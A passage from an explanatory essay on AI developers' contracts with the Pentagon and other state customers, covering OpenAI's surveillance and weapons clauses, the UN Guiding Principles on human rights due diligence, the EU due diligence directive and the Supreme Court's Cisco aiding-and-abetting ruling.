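OpenAI says the department has also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. The two new sentences contain no such exclusion. The Intercept noted that, without the full contract, outsiders could not tell whether the affirmation was binding, and Carson doubted that it was in the contract. Other parts of the military also do intelligence work, and the February text has rules for "intelligence activities", so the parties presumably expected some intelligence work. The exclusion would not be permanent either. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, said that she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards.

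OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the department would have to keep to today's standards even if Congress or the Pentagon relaxed them. The published clauses don't clearly lock in today's rules. Only the weapons directive is cited with the date of a particular version, and the sentence that cites it concerns testing. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are parts of the laws' names. If they determined which version applied, the contract would use FISA without any of the changes Congress has made since 1978, which neither side can have wanted.

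The weapons ban is even easier to weaken, because it applies only where the rules require human control, and the Pentagon could apparently narrow it by changing its own policy. thezvi found that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's claim, although he thought it was arguable for the weapons directive. An unpublished clause could still prove OpenAI right.

### OpenAI's reply to its critics

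OpenAI's main answer is that the contract's wording is only one of several protections. It also provides the model only through the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved. It argues that this is safer than relying on a usage policy, as it says other developers have done. The California court found that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor step in, which partly supports the comparison. That finding does not show whether OpenAI's staff and filters would catch a forbidden use.

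It is also unclear whether the contract lets the filters block a lawful request. thezvi reports that both sides in Anthropic's talks believed a clause allowing all legal use would make it illegal to build filters that deliberately refused legal and otherwise safe requests. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters. The Intercept obtained an amended OpenAI contract with a section titled "System Oversight" that might settle the point, but the government had redacted the whole section.

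Another document the government released described OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the document a Pentagon draft and said it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that the document was not the final version. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon asked for a more compliant model and accepted the company's refusal, which would support the case for negotiating limits.

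OpenAI also relies on the Pentagon's assurance that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and has no plans for it, but the two sides may not mean the same thing by "surveillance." Asked whether the deal would allow large-scale analysis of commercially available data, Mulligan answered that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. If the Pentagon doesn't regard this as surveillance, it could sincerely promise not to conduct surveillance and still collect the data. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that OpenAI could clear up the confusion only by releasing the contract.

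### How the six developers' terms compare

OpenAI and Anthropic have explained their terms publicly. Much less is known about the other four, and most of it comes from journalists and government files. Google and xAI accepted "all lawful use" on the GenAI.mil portal and removed some restrictions from their models, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI accepted the same clause there but supplied ChatGPT with its usual safeguards.

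In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft and three other companies, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026). Meta was not among them, although defence agencies were testing its models in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Hegseth had ordered all such contracts to include "any lawful use" language, so Microsoft's agreement probably contains it.

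| Developer | Uses permitted | Limit on surveillance | Limit on weapons | Whom the surveillance limit protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its Pentagon terms) | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Americans |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No independent control of autonomous weapons where rules require a human | US persons and nationals |
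| Google | All lawful use (GenAI.mil) | None known beyond the law | None known beyond the law | Nobody beyond the law |
| xAI | All lawful use (GenAI.mil) | None known beyond the law | None known beyond the law | Nobody beyond the law |
| Microsoft | Probably any lawful use | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Google and xAI may have negotiated more than the table shows. The Google and xAI papers that The Intercept obtained contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, but by September the government had not released the two companies' contracts for classified networks. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer, and it is unclear whether any of them accepted.

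Anthropic's terms matter less to the Pentagon than they did. In September 2026 the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models, Vincent reported, and an appeals court upheld the department's blacklisting of the company (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

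### Whom the limits protect

Anthropic's ordinary usage policy protects anyone from surveillance without consent, but its Pentagon terms protected only Americans, and only from mass surveillance. So the company set its weakest surveillance limit for one of the customers best able to watch people on a large scale. Police forces got less flexibility than the Pentagon, and some American law enforcement agencies complained that the policy stifled them, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*.

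OpenAI's limit on surveillance covers "U.S. persons and nationals". In American surveillance law, a US person is roughly a citizen or permanent resident, so a foreign student in Ohio or an undocumented worker in Texas would probably fall outside the clause. The limits on weapons don't mention nationality, so they cover foreigners too, and the people most likely to benefit live in countries where the United States fights.

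Neither company hides its willingness to help with foreign intelligence. Amodei explicitly supports lawful uses of this kind. The journalist Jack Poulson says OpenAI did not reply when he asked about its ethical limits on wiretaps of non-Americans.

There is a reasonable case for treating citizens differently from foreigners. A government can arrest its own citizens and use what it learns about them to stay in power, and even the most open democracies spy on foreign armies and terrorists. But these reasons mainly justify watching particular foreigners for particular purposes. Amodei's worry about assembling scattered records into a picture of somebody's whole life applies just as much to foreigners as to citizens.

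OpenAI's clause, like Anthropic's, protects only Americans, so it would not stop the interior ministry from summarising every call in the province. The developer would instead have to specify the forbidden conduct, for instance by banning the analysis of calls between people who are not individually under suspicion, whatever their nationality and even if an emergency law allows it. The ministry might well refuse to sign, and the developer would then have to decide whether to drop the clause or lose the sale.

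## The view that human rights standards bind developers whatever the law says

A developer that sets limits by contract chooses whom those limits protect, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on surveillance protected only Americans. Under international human rights standards, a company has no such choice, because everyone whose calls the interior ministry summarises has a right to privacy, whatever their nationality. On this view, the developer must respect that right even if the emergency law permits the interception and the contract permits the analysis. Courts can rarely enforce this responsibility, so it binds developers mostly in a moral and political sense. Supporters of the view reply that governments have already agreed on the rights involved, and that companies have a detailed procedure for dealing with customers who may violate them.

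### What the Guiding Principles require

The procedure comes from the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011, according to Shift's *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. The principles give states a duty to protect people from abuse, including abuse by companies, and give companies a separate responsibility to respect human rights.

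The companies' responsibility applies wherever they operate and "over and above compliance with national laws". It stays the same even when a government ignores its own obligations. It covers at least the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two main UN human rights treaties, including the right to privacy. In armed conflicts, companies should also respect the laws of war.

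What a company has to do about a particular harm depends on how it is involved. The Guiding Principles distinguish three forms of involvement, which would look like this in the ministry's case:

| Involvement | Meaning | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | The developer's own acts or omissions do the harm | Its staff leak intercepted calls that the ministry gave them for testing | Stop, prevent a repeat and provide a remedy |
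| Contributing | The developer's acts or omissions help someone else do the harm | It tunes the model to pick out protest organisers, whom the police then jail | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and provide or help with a remedy |
| Directly linked | A customer does the harm with the developer's product, without any contribution from the developer | The police use an ordinary summarising tool for the same purpose without telling the developer | Use or build leverage and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship; a remedy is optional |

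Leverage is the company's ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A company with too little leverage can try to get more, for example by offering training to the customer or acting together with other companies.

A developer that sells its models through a reseller can still be linked to harm done with them. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's business relationships include those with any company in its value chain and any state body directly linked to its products. So OpenAI's reply that it had no partnership with Israel's military would not settle whether the military's use of its models linked OpenAI to any resulting harm.

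### When a linked developer becomes a contributor

The Guiding Principles don't explain exactly how to tell whether a company has contributed to a harm or is only linked to it. The 2018 due diligence guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, offers a test. A contribution must be substantial, and the factors to consider are how far the company encouraged or enabled the harm, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and whether its precautions reduced the risk. According to the UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the principles, a company contributes, for example, if it gives a government data on internet users and the government uses the data to trace and prosecute dissidents.

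Suppose the ministry bought a standard summarising tool through the cloud company, and the police later used it to find protest organisers. The developer would start out as merely linked to the arrests. Several facts could make it a contributor:

- It adapted the model for the job, for instance by training it on the province's dialect and on examples of "subversive" speech.
- It knew about the emergency law, or could have read about it in any newspaper, and sold the tool anyway without extra precautions.
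- It switched off a safeguard at the ministry's request, and the safeguard would have blocked the requests in question.
- Its engineers helped the police write prompts or fix the system while the arrests were going on.
- It received credible reports of the arrests and did nothing for months.

The last of these matters because failures to act count too. The UN human rights office made the same point about banks in 2017, advising that a bank that learns of an abuse linked to its loans and takes no reasonable steps over time may come to contribute to the abuse.

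None of these facts is decisive alone. Anthropic itself, for instance, made Claude Gov refuse fewer requests. That change would count strongly towards contribution if an agency used the model for an abuse that the ordinary version would have refused to help with, but it would count for little if the ordinary version would have helped too. Companies also have a reason to describe themselves as linked to an abuse rather than contributing to it, since a contributor has to help repair the damage.

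### The interior ministry's purchase, step by step

A company is supposed to find and deal with such harms through human rights due diligence. The developer should begin before it signs anything, because the terms of the contract can raise or lower the risk. It would ask who approves the ministry's interceptions, whether a judge reviews them, what the police did with earlier recordings, and how accurately the model handles the province's language.

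The developer should also consult the people who might be harmed. People under secret surveillance are hard to consult, so the Guiding Principles allow a company to consult independent experts and human rights defenders instead. A sensible developer would do this without exposing local activists to the ministry. It would also repeat the assessment when circumstances change, as they would under the emergency law.

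If the sale goes through a cloud company, the developer may not hear about it. The developer could require resellers to notify it of sales to police, intelligence services and armed forces. A company with too many customers to check may start with those whose work or location carries the greatest risk, so the developer would not have to investigate every local government that buys a translation tool.

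Next, the developer ranks the possible harms by severity, which depends on how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether anyone can put them right. Only harm to people counts, not damage to the developer's reputation. A false summary that leads to torture would rank near the top even if it happened to one person. The loss of privacy across a province would also rank high because it affects so many people, although most of them would never notice it. Exposing a journalist's source could rank high because it may be impossible to reverse. A misspelt name in a file would usually rank low, unless the police arrest people because of what the file says. No formula exists for comparing a few grave harms with many smaller ones, so two careful assessors could disagree about the order.

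The developer then chooses safeguards to match. Besides banning the ministry from analysing the calls of people who are not under suspicion, it could require an officer to listen to the original recording before any arrest, and refuse to adapt the model for political monitoring. It could also limit the licence to six months, so that the ministry has to renew it. These terms are much easier to obtain before delivery, when the ministry still needs something from the developer. If the ministry refuses, the developer might gain leverage by agreeing a common position with the cloud company or other developers, as far as competition law allows.

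Once the system is running, the developer has to track whether the safeguards work. It typically has no logs, so the contract would need to require the ministry to report how many calls the system summarised, what share of them were covered by an individual warrant, and how often an independent reviewer found errors in a sample. The developer should compare these figures with what lawyers and local groups report. The ministry may say that all of this is secret. If the developer accepts that, it can no longer tell whether it is meeting its responsibility, and it should have considered this possibility before making the sale.

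Companies whose work carries a risk of severe harm are expected to report formally on what they do about it, in enough detail for outsiders to judge the response. The report must not endanger the people affected, and it may leave out legitimate commercial secrets. In this case the developer could probably disclose that it sells to the ministry, what it forbids the ministry to do, and how often it found breaches, without revealing whose calls the police were recording.

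To provide remedy, the developer should run or join a complaints channel open to people in the province, not just to customers. If it contributed to a wrongful arrest, it might pay compensation, preserve evidence for a court and press the ministry to correct its files. If it was only linked to the arrest, it could do these things voluntarily. Few victims would complain, because few would learn that a model had summarised their calls.

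### Responsible exit

A developer that lacks the leverage to stop the abuse and cannot gain more should consider ending the relationship, but it first has to consider whom that would hurt. If the ministry's emergency line uses the same model to translate for callers, the developer could end the interception work and keep supporting the emergency line. If the ministry would switch to a less accurate model, leaving might lead to more wrongful arrests. Almost any supplier can claim that its replacement would be worse, so the developer should have some evidence for that claim.

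The Guiding Principles make some allowance for relationships that are "crucial" to a company, which means they provide something essential that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere. That definition fits a sole supplier of a vital part better than a high-paying customer. Even in a crucial relationship, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. A developer that stays has to show it is still trying to reduce the harm, and must also accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

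How fully a developer can exit also depends on how its technology is deployed. Microsoft could cut off services to an Israeli military unit, but a developer whose model already runs on a closed government network may only be able to withhold the next version.

### What UN bodies have said about AI and state customers

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project covers how technology companies should apply the Guiding Principles. Its 2020 papers treat what customers do with a product as part of the company's responsibility. In July 2026 it was still working on a guide to due diligence for individual products, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board*, which describes a panel the office helped hold in Geneva. The OECD's speaker on the panel thought companies already had the framework they needed and that the problem was getting it implemented and enforced consistently.

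*Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights*, a short guide from the UN Global Compact, the UN's corporate responsibility initiative, advises companies not ready for full due diligence to start by asking customers how they use the technology. Even asking this would be a change for a developer whose models reach the police through two intermediaries. The guide also says that companies that design the technology should build in safeguards, and that those that distribute it should assess the effects on end users.

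The most detailed UN discussion of government purchases of AI is the UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), written by a working group of independent experts. It mainly addresses states and companies that buy AI, but notes that the responsibility to respect human rights covers every stage of a system's life. The working group found that states use AI for defence and intelligence with "minimal, if any, transparency". It had received reports of China using facial recognition to identify dissenters and ethnic minorities, and of AI being used to identify human rights defenders in India and the Philippines.

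The working group also found gaps in the newest AI laws. The EU's AI Act bans certain systems within the bloc but lets companies export them, and it exempts police and migration authorities from listing their high-risk systems in a public database. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI has exemptions for national security and defence. In a statement carried by ReliefWeb, the experts called on states to set red lines against AI systems for mass surveillance and predictive policing, and said businesses "cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities".

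The working group thinks buyers have leverage over developers. A single company may be too small to make a developer improve its model, so it should join with others, and governments can write human rights terms into their tenders. Where the buyer is the likely abuser, developers would have to put pressure on the buyer instead. The report notes that only a few large businesses design and develop AI, which limits buyers' choices. It treats this as a problem for governments, but it also suggests that developers acting together could have considerable leverage over a ministry.

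In June 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights said that states should carry out due diligence throughout an AI system's life, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. In policing, border control and military work, states should not use systems whose risks they cannot effectively reduce. The High Commissioner also wants public registers of government AI, independent audits and a right to contest decisions. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* describes a further call for binding due diligence requirements on developers.

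The legal scholar Juan García Salamanca notes in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the report holds states responsible for risks they knew or ought to have known about. A state therefore cannot claim ignorance of biased or faulty systems when researchers have already documented the problem. A similar test would be demanding for developers, who often publish research on their own models' failures. García Salamanca also observes that the report proposes no binding mechanism for states that lack the political will to comply. The interior ministry may lack that will if it wants the surveillance. Asking it to assess its own surveillance would then do little, and the developer's own checks would matter more.

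### What is legally binding

Shift notes that the Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law. A developer would not break the law merely by ignoring them, although the same conduct might be illegal for other reasons.

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are also voluntary recommendations from governments to companies. The 2023 update made clearer that due diligence extends to what happens downstream and added expectations about technology. Unlike the Guiding Principles, the Guidelines come with a complaints system. Participating governments, including the United States, must maintain a National Contact Point, an office where people can bring a case against a company. The office can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order the company to stop a sale or pay anyone.

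The EU has gone further. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) turns much of the due diligence procedure into law. The EU postponed it in 2025 and then narrowed it through the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The revised text took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states now have to write it into national law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records. The main dates and terms are as follows:

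| Subject | Rule after the 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | More than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU |
| National laws due | 26 July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | From 26 July 2029 |
| Public reporting | For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2030 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover |
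| Lawsuits by victims | Under national law, with a right to full compensation where a company is liable |
| Review | By 26 July 2031 |

Companies must exceed the size thresholds for two years in a row. Microsoft, Google and Meta are clearly large enough.

Even for them, the directive covers only a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities", not what a customer does with a product. Downstream, that chain includes only business partners who distribute, transport or store a product for the company. The cloud company's distribution of the model might fall within it, although the text refers to products and a hosted model may count as a service. The ministry's analysis of phone calls would fall outside it. The chain also excludes the distribution of export-controlled products once a government has authorised the export, which removes some of the most sensitive surveillance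 and military technology.

The directive may still cover a developer that adapts a model for political monitoring or runs the analysis on its own servers, because that developer is arguably causing harm through its own operations, which the directive covers. National courts and regulators will not be able to decide this until the rules apply in 2029.

The omission was deliberate. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* records that campaigners asked during the original negotiations for a law covering the whole value chain. The 2031 review has to consider whether to change the definition of the chain. Until then, the EU's binding duty ends just before the stage at which a ministry would abuse a model. Even within the chain, the directive does not require business partners to disclose classified information, so a security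 agency could lawfully refuse to answer many of a developer's questions.

### What developers have published

Microsoft, Google and Meta have all publicly committed to the Guiding Principles. They are older companies with long experience of government demands for users' data, and their policies predate their current AI businesses. A general commitment doesn't show how a company decided on a particular government contract.

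Microsoft has come closest to assessing such sales in public. Under pressure from shareholders, it agreed in 2021 to commission an outside review of the human rights effects of its licences to US police and immigration agencies. The law firm Foley Hoag carried out the review, which covered cloud and AI products in general, before governments had begun to buy large language models on any scale. The UN Global Compact also praises an unnamed "large multinational technology company", whose description fits Microsoft, for annual reports on responsible AI that cover its oversight of sensitive uses. The Compact credits the company with fewer incidents of misuse but gives no figures.

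In 2019, Google published a summary of an outside assessment of its tool for recognising celebrities in video, a product that has little to do with policing. OpenAI and Anthropic have published usage policies, threat reports and, in their dispute with the Pentagon, much about their contract limits. These documents show what the companies forbid and whom they have banned. An impact assessment would have to explain whom a sale might harm, how the company ranked those harms and what it did about them. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has published one for any government customer.

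### Whether a voluntary standard can do much

Critics can fairly say that a developer may endorse the Guiding Principles, sell to the ministry and suffer no penalty. Rivals that skip due diligence can sign contracts faster, which gives the ministry good reason to prefer them.

Voluntary standards can still affect behaviour when others press companies to follow them. Investors can demand assessments, as Microsoft's did. Employees and journalists can hold a company to its published promises. Governments can make compliance a condition of their contracts. Britain told the Human Rights Council in 2025 that it expects all businesses to carry out due diligence on AI in line with the Guiding Principles, according to the UK Government's *UN Human Rights Council 59*. But most of these pressures depend on somebody finding out about the sale, and outsiders learn least about secret work for security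 agencies.

Without penalties, a developer's lawyers may also prefer that it not investigate the ministry, because a plaintiff could later use the findings against the developer. The Guiding Principles state that thorough due diligence should help a company show that it took every reasonable step, but will not automatically clear it of liability. Companies would have more reason to investigate if courts treated deliberate ignorance no better than knowledge.

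So the critics are largely right about enforcement, which is a reason to want binding rules. But a developer may still owe the people of the province something until those rules exist.

### Whether it is too vague for general-purpose products

Due diligence developed around companies with identifiable suppliers and sites, such as a clothing brand's factory or a mining company's pit. A language model has no fixed purpose, so its developer cannot predict everything that millions of users might do with it or every harm that might result.

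Developers can more easily foresee how a model will be used when the customer is a declared state body. There are relatively few interior ministries, armies and intelligence services, their powers are usually a matter of public record, and their past conduct is often well documented. Even if a developer can't foresee every use, it can foresee that a ministry that intercepts a province's calls will want to search them. Undeclared accounts are harder, because the developer may not learn that it has a state customer until the user asks for something revealing.

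Developers must still use judgement in applying these standards. The Guiding Principles set no number of wrongful arrests after which a developer must leave, and no limit on how long it may keep trying to persuade the ministry. Whether an interference with privacy is arbitrary is also disputed, especially during a real insurgency. Supporters of government control would object that a company is once again overruling public officials. The company is at least applying rights that governments have recognised, which gives it less freedom than a usage policy it wrote alone. But it still has to interpret those rights, and it has a financial interest in doing so leniently. Its judgement would be easier to trust if it used independent assessors and published its reasons.

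### Whether it conflicts with a home state's orders

A developer might have to choose between following human rights standards and obeying its own government. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should obey applicable law. When that law conflicts with human rights, they should honour the rights as far as they can and be able to show that they tried. The Principles do not call for companies to break the law.

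The law and human rights standards conflict less often than this suggests, because most laws that permit surveillance don't require anyone to sell the tools for it. The emergency law allows the ministry to intercept calls, but the developer can refuse to supply the tools without breaking the law. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" was a condition of doing business, so Anthropic also broke no law by turning it down, whatever the consequences.

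By contrast, Anthropic would have faced a true conflict between the law and human rights standards if Hegseth had carried out his threat to compel it under the Defense Production Act and the courts had upheld the order. The company could have followed the Guiding Principles by challenging the order in court, supplying no more than it required, declining voluntary work on surveillance features, and telling the public as much as the law allowed. These steps might not have protected the people the government wanted to watch, and a secrecy order could have prevented Anthropic from showing that it had taken them.

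## Liability for aiding abuses: the Cisco case and US law

A developer that ignores human rights standards usually faces no legal penalty. Courts could impose one by making companies that knowingly helped abusive customers compensate the victims. Lawyers call this aiding-and-abetting liability, and for decades they used it to sue American companies over abuses by foreign governments. On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended the main way to bring those lawsuits in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The plaintiffs had accused Cisco, which makes networking equipment, of tailoring part of China's internet surveillance system to find members of a banned religious movement. Few American cases resemble the interior ministry's purchase as closely.

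### Substantial help and state of mind

Anyone who sues a supplier for aiding and abetting has to prove that its help had a substantial effect on the wrong and that it acted with the required state of mind. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, traced both elements to the trials that followed the Second World War. The Supreme Court later reversed that ruling on other grounds.

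Help can be substantial even if what is supplied is harmless in itself. A British tribunal convicted the owner of a chemical company and his deputy for selling Zyklon B, a delousing agent, to the SS, knowing that the SS would use it to kill people. Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, gave rebels in Sierra Leone satellite phones and a long-range radio. Judges counted this against him because the equipment helped the rebels run operations in which they committed atrocities. Helping to find victims counts too. A Rwandan army chaplain aided killings by pointing out Tutsi refugees to soldiers. A supplier can still be liable even if the police also used its system to catch burglars.

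Courts disagree more about the state of mind required for liability. Under the knowledge standard, the supplier need only have known that its help would probably contribute to a crime, even if it didn't know which one. Under the purpose standard, the supplier must have helped in order to bring about the crime. By 2023 the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits had adopted the knowledge standard, while the Second and Fourth required purpose, a word they took from the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

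Whether the law requires knowledge or purpose decides most supplier cases, because suppliers usually want the money and don't care about the crime. Suppose a developer sells a ministry a tool for finding protest organisers after reading that the police beat the ones they catch. The developer knows that the sale will probably lead to more beatings, but it would be just as happy with the sale if the police never touched anyone. In a New York lawsuit, the plaintiffs alleged that IBM had designed the technology behind the identity documents of apartheid South Africa. The Second Circuit accepted that such design work in the United States could support a claim, but it ruled for IBM because the complaint did not show the required state of mind.

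Some suppliers escape liability even under the knowledge standard. Another post-war tribunal acquitted men accused over poison gas sales to German security forces, because the evidence did not show that they knew what the gas was for. The purpose standard may also be less demanding than it sounds, since the treaty does not define "purpose" and some scholars think it covers anyone who knows that a crime will follow in the ordinary course of events. The Ninth Circuit thought the complaint against Cisco would probably meet either standard, because Cisco had allegedly tailored its product to the persecution to win the contracts.

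### The Alien Tort Statute

A foreign victim who wants compensation from an American company needs a law that allows the suit. From 1980 that was usually the Alien Tort Statute, a single sentence from 1789 that gives federal courts jurisdiction when a foreigner sues over a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". Congress passed it after assaults on foreign diplomats embarrassed the new country, and hardly anyone used it for almost two centuries. In 1980, an appeals court in New York allowed a foreign father to use it to sue over the torture and killing of his son, and other victims followed.

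The Supreme Court first interpreted the statute in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). It said judges could allow new kinds of claim only for breaches of rules as definite and widely accepted as the old bans on piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct (an official promise of safe passage). Even then, judges had to consider the practical consequences, including for foreign policy. *Kiobel* (2013) barred claims over conduct outside the United States, and *Jesner* (2018) barred claims against foreign corporations. *Nestlé* (2021) added that general corporate activity in the United States, such as making decisions at headquarters, was not a close enough connection to the country to support a claim.

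After these rulings, a plaintiff had to sue an American company that had done much of the harmful work in the United States. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* pointed out that the claims against Cisco met these narrow requirements.

### What the plaintiffs said Cisco did

No court has held a trial on the following allegations. Falun Gong is a religious movement that began in China in the 1990s and had at least 70 million followers by 1999. That year the Communist Party called for a "douzheng", or violent struggle, against it. The Party and the police wanted a nationwide surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to find followers online, but China did not yet have the technology for it.

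According to the complaint, Cisco ran an energetic sales campaign in which its chief executive, John Chambers, met China's president several times, starting in 1998, and company brochures presented its services as useful to the douzheng. Cisco then won several contracts. Its engineers in California allegedly designed a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity typical of Falun Gong followers, and regularly added new ones to the software. Other features allegedly tracked followers in real time and kept lifetime profiles of them, including records of their interrogations. Cisco also allegedly trained officers from Office 610, the Party unit set up to persecute the movement.

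The fourteen plaintiffs were thirteen Chinese nationals and one American, Charles Lee. According to a court brief quoted in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026), officers beat one woman with an electric baton in sessions where they referred to information from the Golden Shield. They also used information the system had collected about another plaintiff's wife to threaten her.

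### Fifteen years in court

The plaintiffs sued on 19 May 2011, and a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case in September 2014. In *Doe I et al v. Cisco Systems, Inc. et al* (2014), he accepted that they had properly alleged that Cisco customised the system for Chinese law enforcement. But nobody had planned or carried out the torture in the United States, and the judge saw no proper allegation that Cisco knew about it in advance. He reasoned that even if Cisco knew the police would use the Golden Shield to arrest followers, it did not necessarily know the police would torture them. A customised product could still serve many ordinary policing purposes.

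In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived the claims against Cisco by two votes to one. It pointed to a Cisco presentation that allegedly listed the douzheng against Falun Gong among the project's main purposes, and to seven shareholder resolutions between 2002 and 2010 that raised human rights concerns. The State Department had also reported on the torture and detention of followers every year since 1999. The court held that these allegations, if true, met the knowledge requirement for aiding and abetting. It found a sufficient connection to the United States in the design, chip manufacturing and technical support that the plaintiffs said Cisco carried out in California.

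Judge Morgan Christen agreed with the majority's general analysis of aiding and abetting but would not have applied it here. A court could not hold Cisco liable without also finding that China's government had violated international law, and she feared the effect on US relations with China. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, over the dissent of six judges. Cisco then took the case to the Supreme Court.

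### The Supreme Court's decision

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on both laws in the case. It held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new claims for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute. The court reasoned that nobody can sue a company for aiding a violation if nobody can sue over the violation. It also held, by eight votes to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, under which Lee had sued two Cisco executives, does not cover aiding and abetting either.

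Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion rests mainly on the separation of powers. Congress decides who may sue for what, and the Constitution gives it the power to define offences against the law of nations. Congress and the president also run foreign policy, which these cases almost always affect. Even a suit against an American company generally requires a court to judge what a foreign state did. In cases since *Sosa*, the court had held that judges may not create a new kind of lawsuit if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want it. Barrett found one such reason in the foreign policy risk and a second in the 1991 Act, which already offers torture victims a limited remedy. The court had never approved a new claim under *Sosa*, and she concluded that the cases in which it could were a "null set". She left in place the three old claims, over piracy, ambassadors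 and safe conduct.

The 1991 Act allows damages from anyone who, acting with a foreign state's authority, "subjects" a person to torture. Barrett noted that Congress had not mentioned aiding and abetting in the Act, though it has in other laws, and reasoned that "subjects" implies a closer causal connection than mere assistance. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but rejected the idea that Congress must use the exact words "aiding and abetting" to create such liability.

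Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent accuses the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She argues that the Congress of 1789 expected judges to hear claims based on international law without waiting for further legislation, and that no later Congress has told them to stop. She would have judges weigh the danger to foreign policy case by case. In this case, Congress and the executive had repeatedly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the lawsuit. Kagan and Jackson joined her on the Alien Tort Statute, but she alone would have allowed Lee's claim under the 1991 Act. In her view, someone who equips a torture chamber or tells the torturer about a victim's weaknesses subjects the victim to torture.

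Her argument about foreign policy is persuasive in this case, because the government had already said publicly most of what a verdict against Cisco would have implied about China. But Barrett was choosing a rule for every case, including ones where a verdict would be an unwelcome surprise to the State Department.

The ruling removed a way to sue. The court did not find that Cisco's alleged conduct was acceptable or lawful under international law. Cisco did not dispute before the justices that international law forbids the abuses alleged in the complaint and recognises liability for aiding them. Barrett acknowledged that such lawsuits often involve "heinous and inhumane acts" and suggested that Congress, the president or "other international actors" might provide redress. Some claims remain possible under other American laws and in foreign courts. The plaintiffs won nothing, and the U.S. Supreme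 Court's formal judgment, *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe I, et al* (2026), ordered them to pay Cisco $3,685.64 in costs.

### Business groups and human rights lawyers

Companies' best argument is that they need to know in advance which sales could get them sued. A manufacturer can check an export list before it ships a product, but it will have much more trouble predicting how a jury will judge a foreign police force ten years later. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, stresses that Cisco's sales were lawful and that Commerce Department rules permitted them. The ruling gives clarity to multinationals working where abuses may occur, according to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026).

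The cost of litigation is a related complaint. Cisco spent fifteen years on a case that never reached trial, and a company facing that prospect may settle even a weak claim. Plaintiffs rarely won final judgments under the Alien Tort Statute, but many obtained settlements, some worth millions of dollars. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cisco Slams The Door on ATS* (2026), businesses will no longer have to choose between a costly settlement and risky litigation.

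The Ninth Circuit identified a weakness in the argument from export rules. The rules Cisco relied on required licences for police equipment such as batons, whips and shields, and did not cover networking products. A government that leaves a product out of its export rules hasn't necessarily considered how a company might customise it for persecution.

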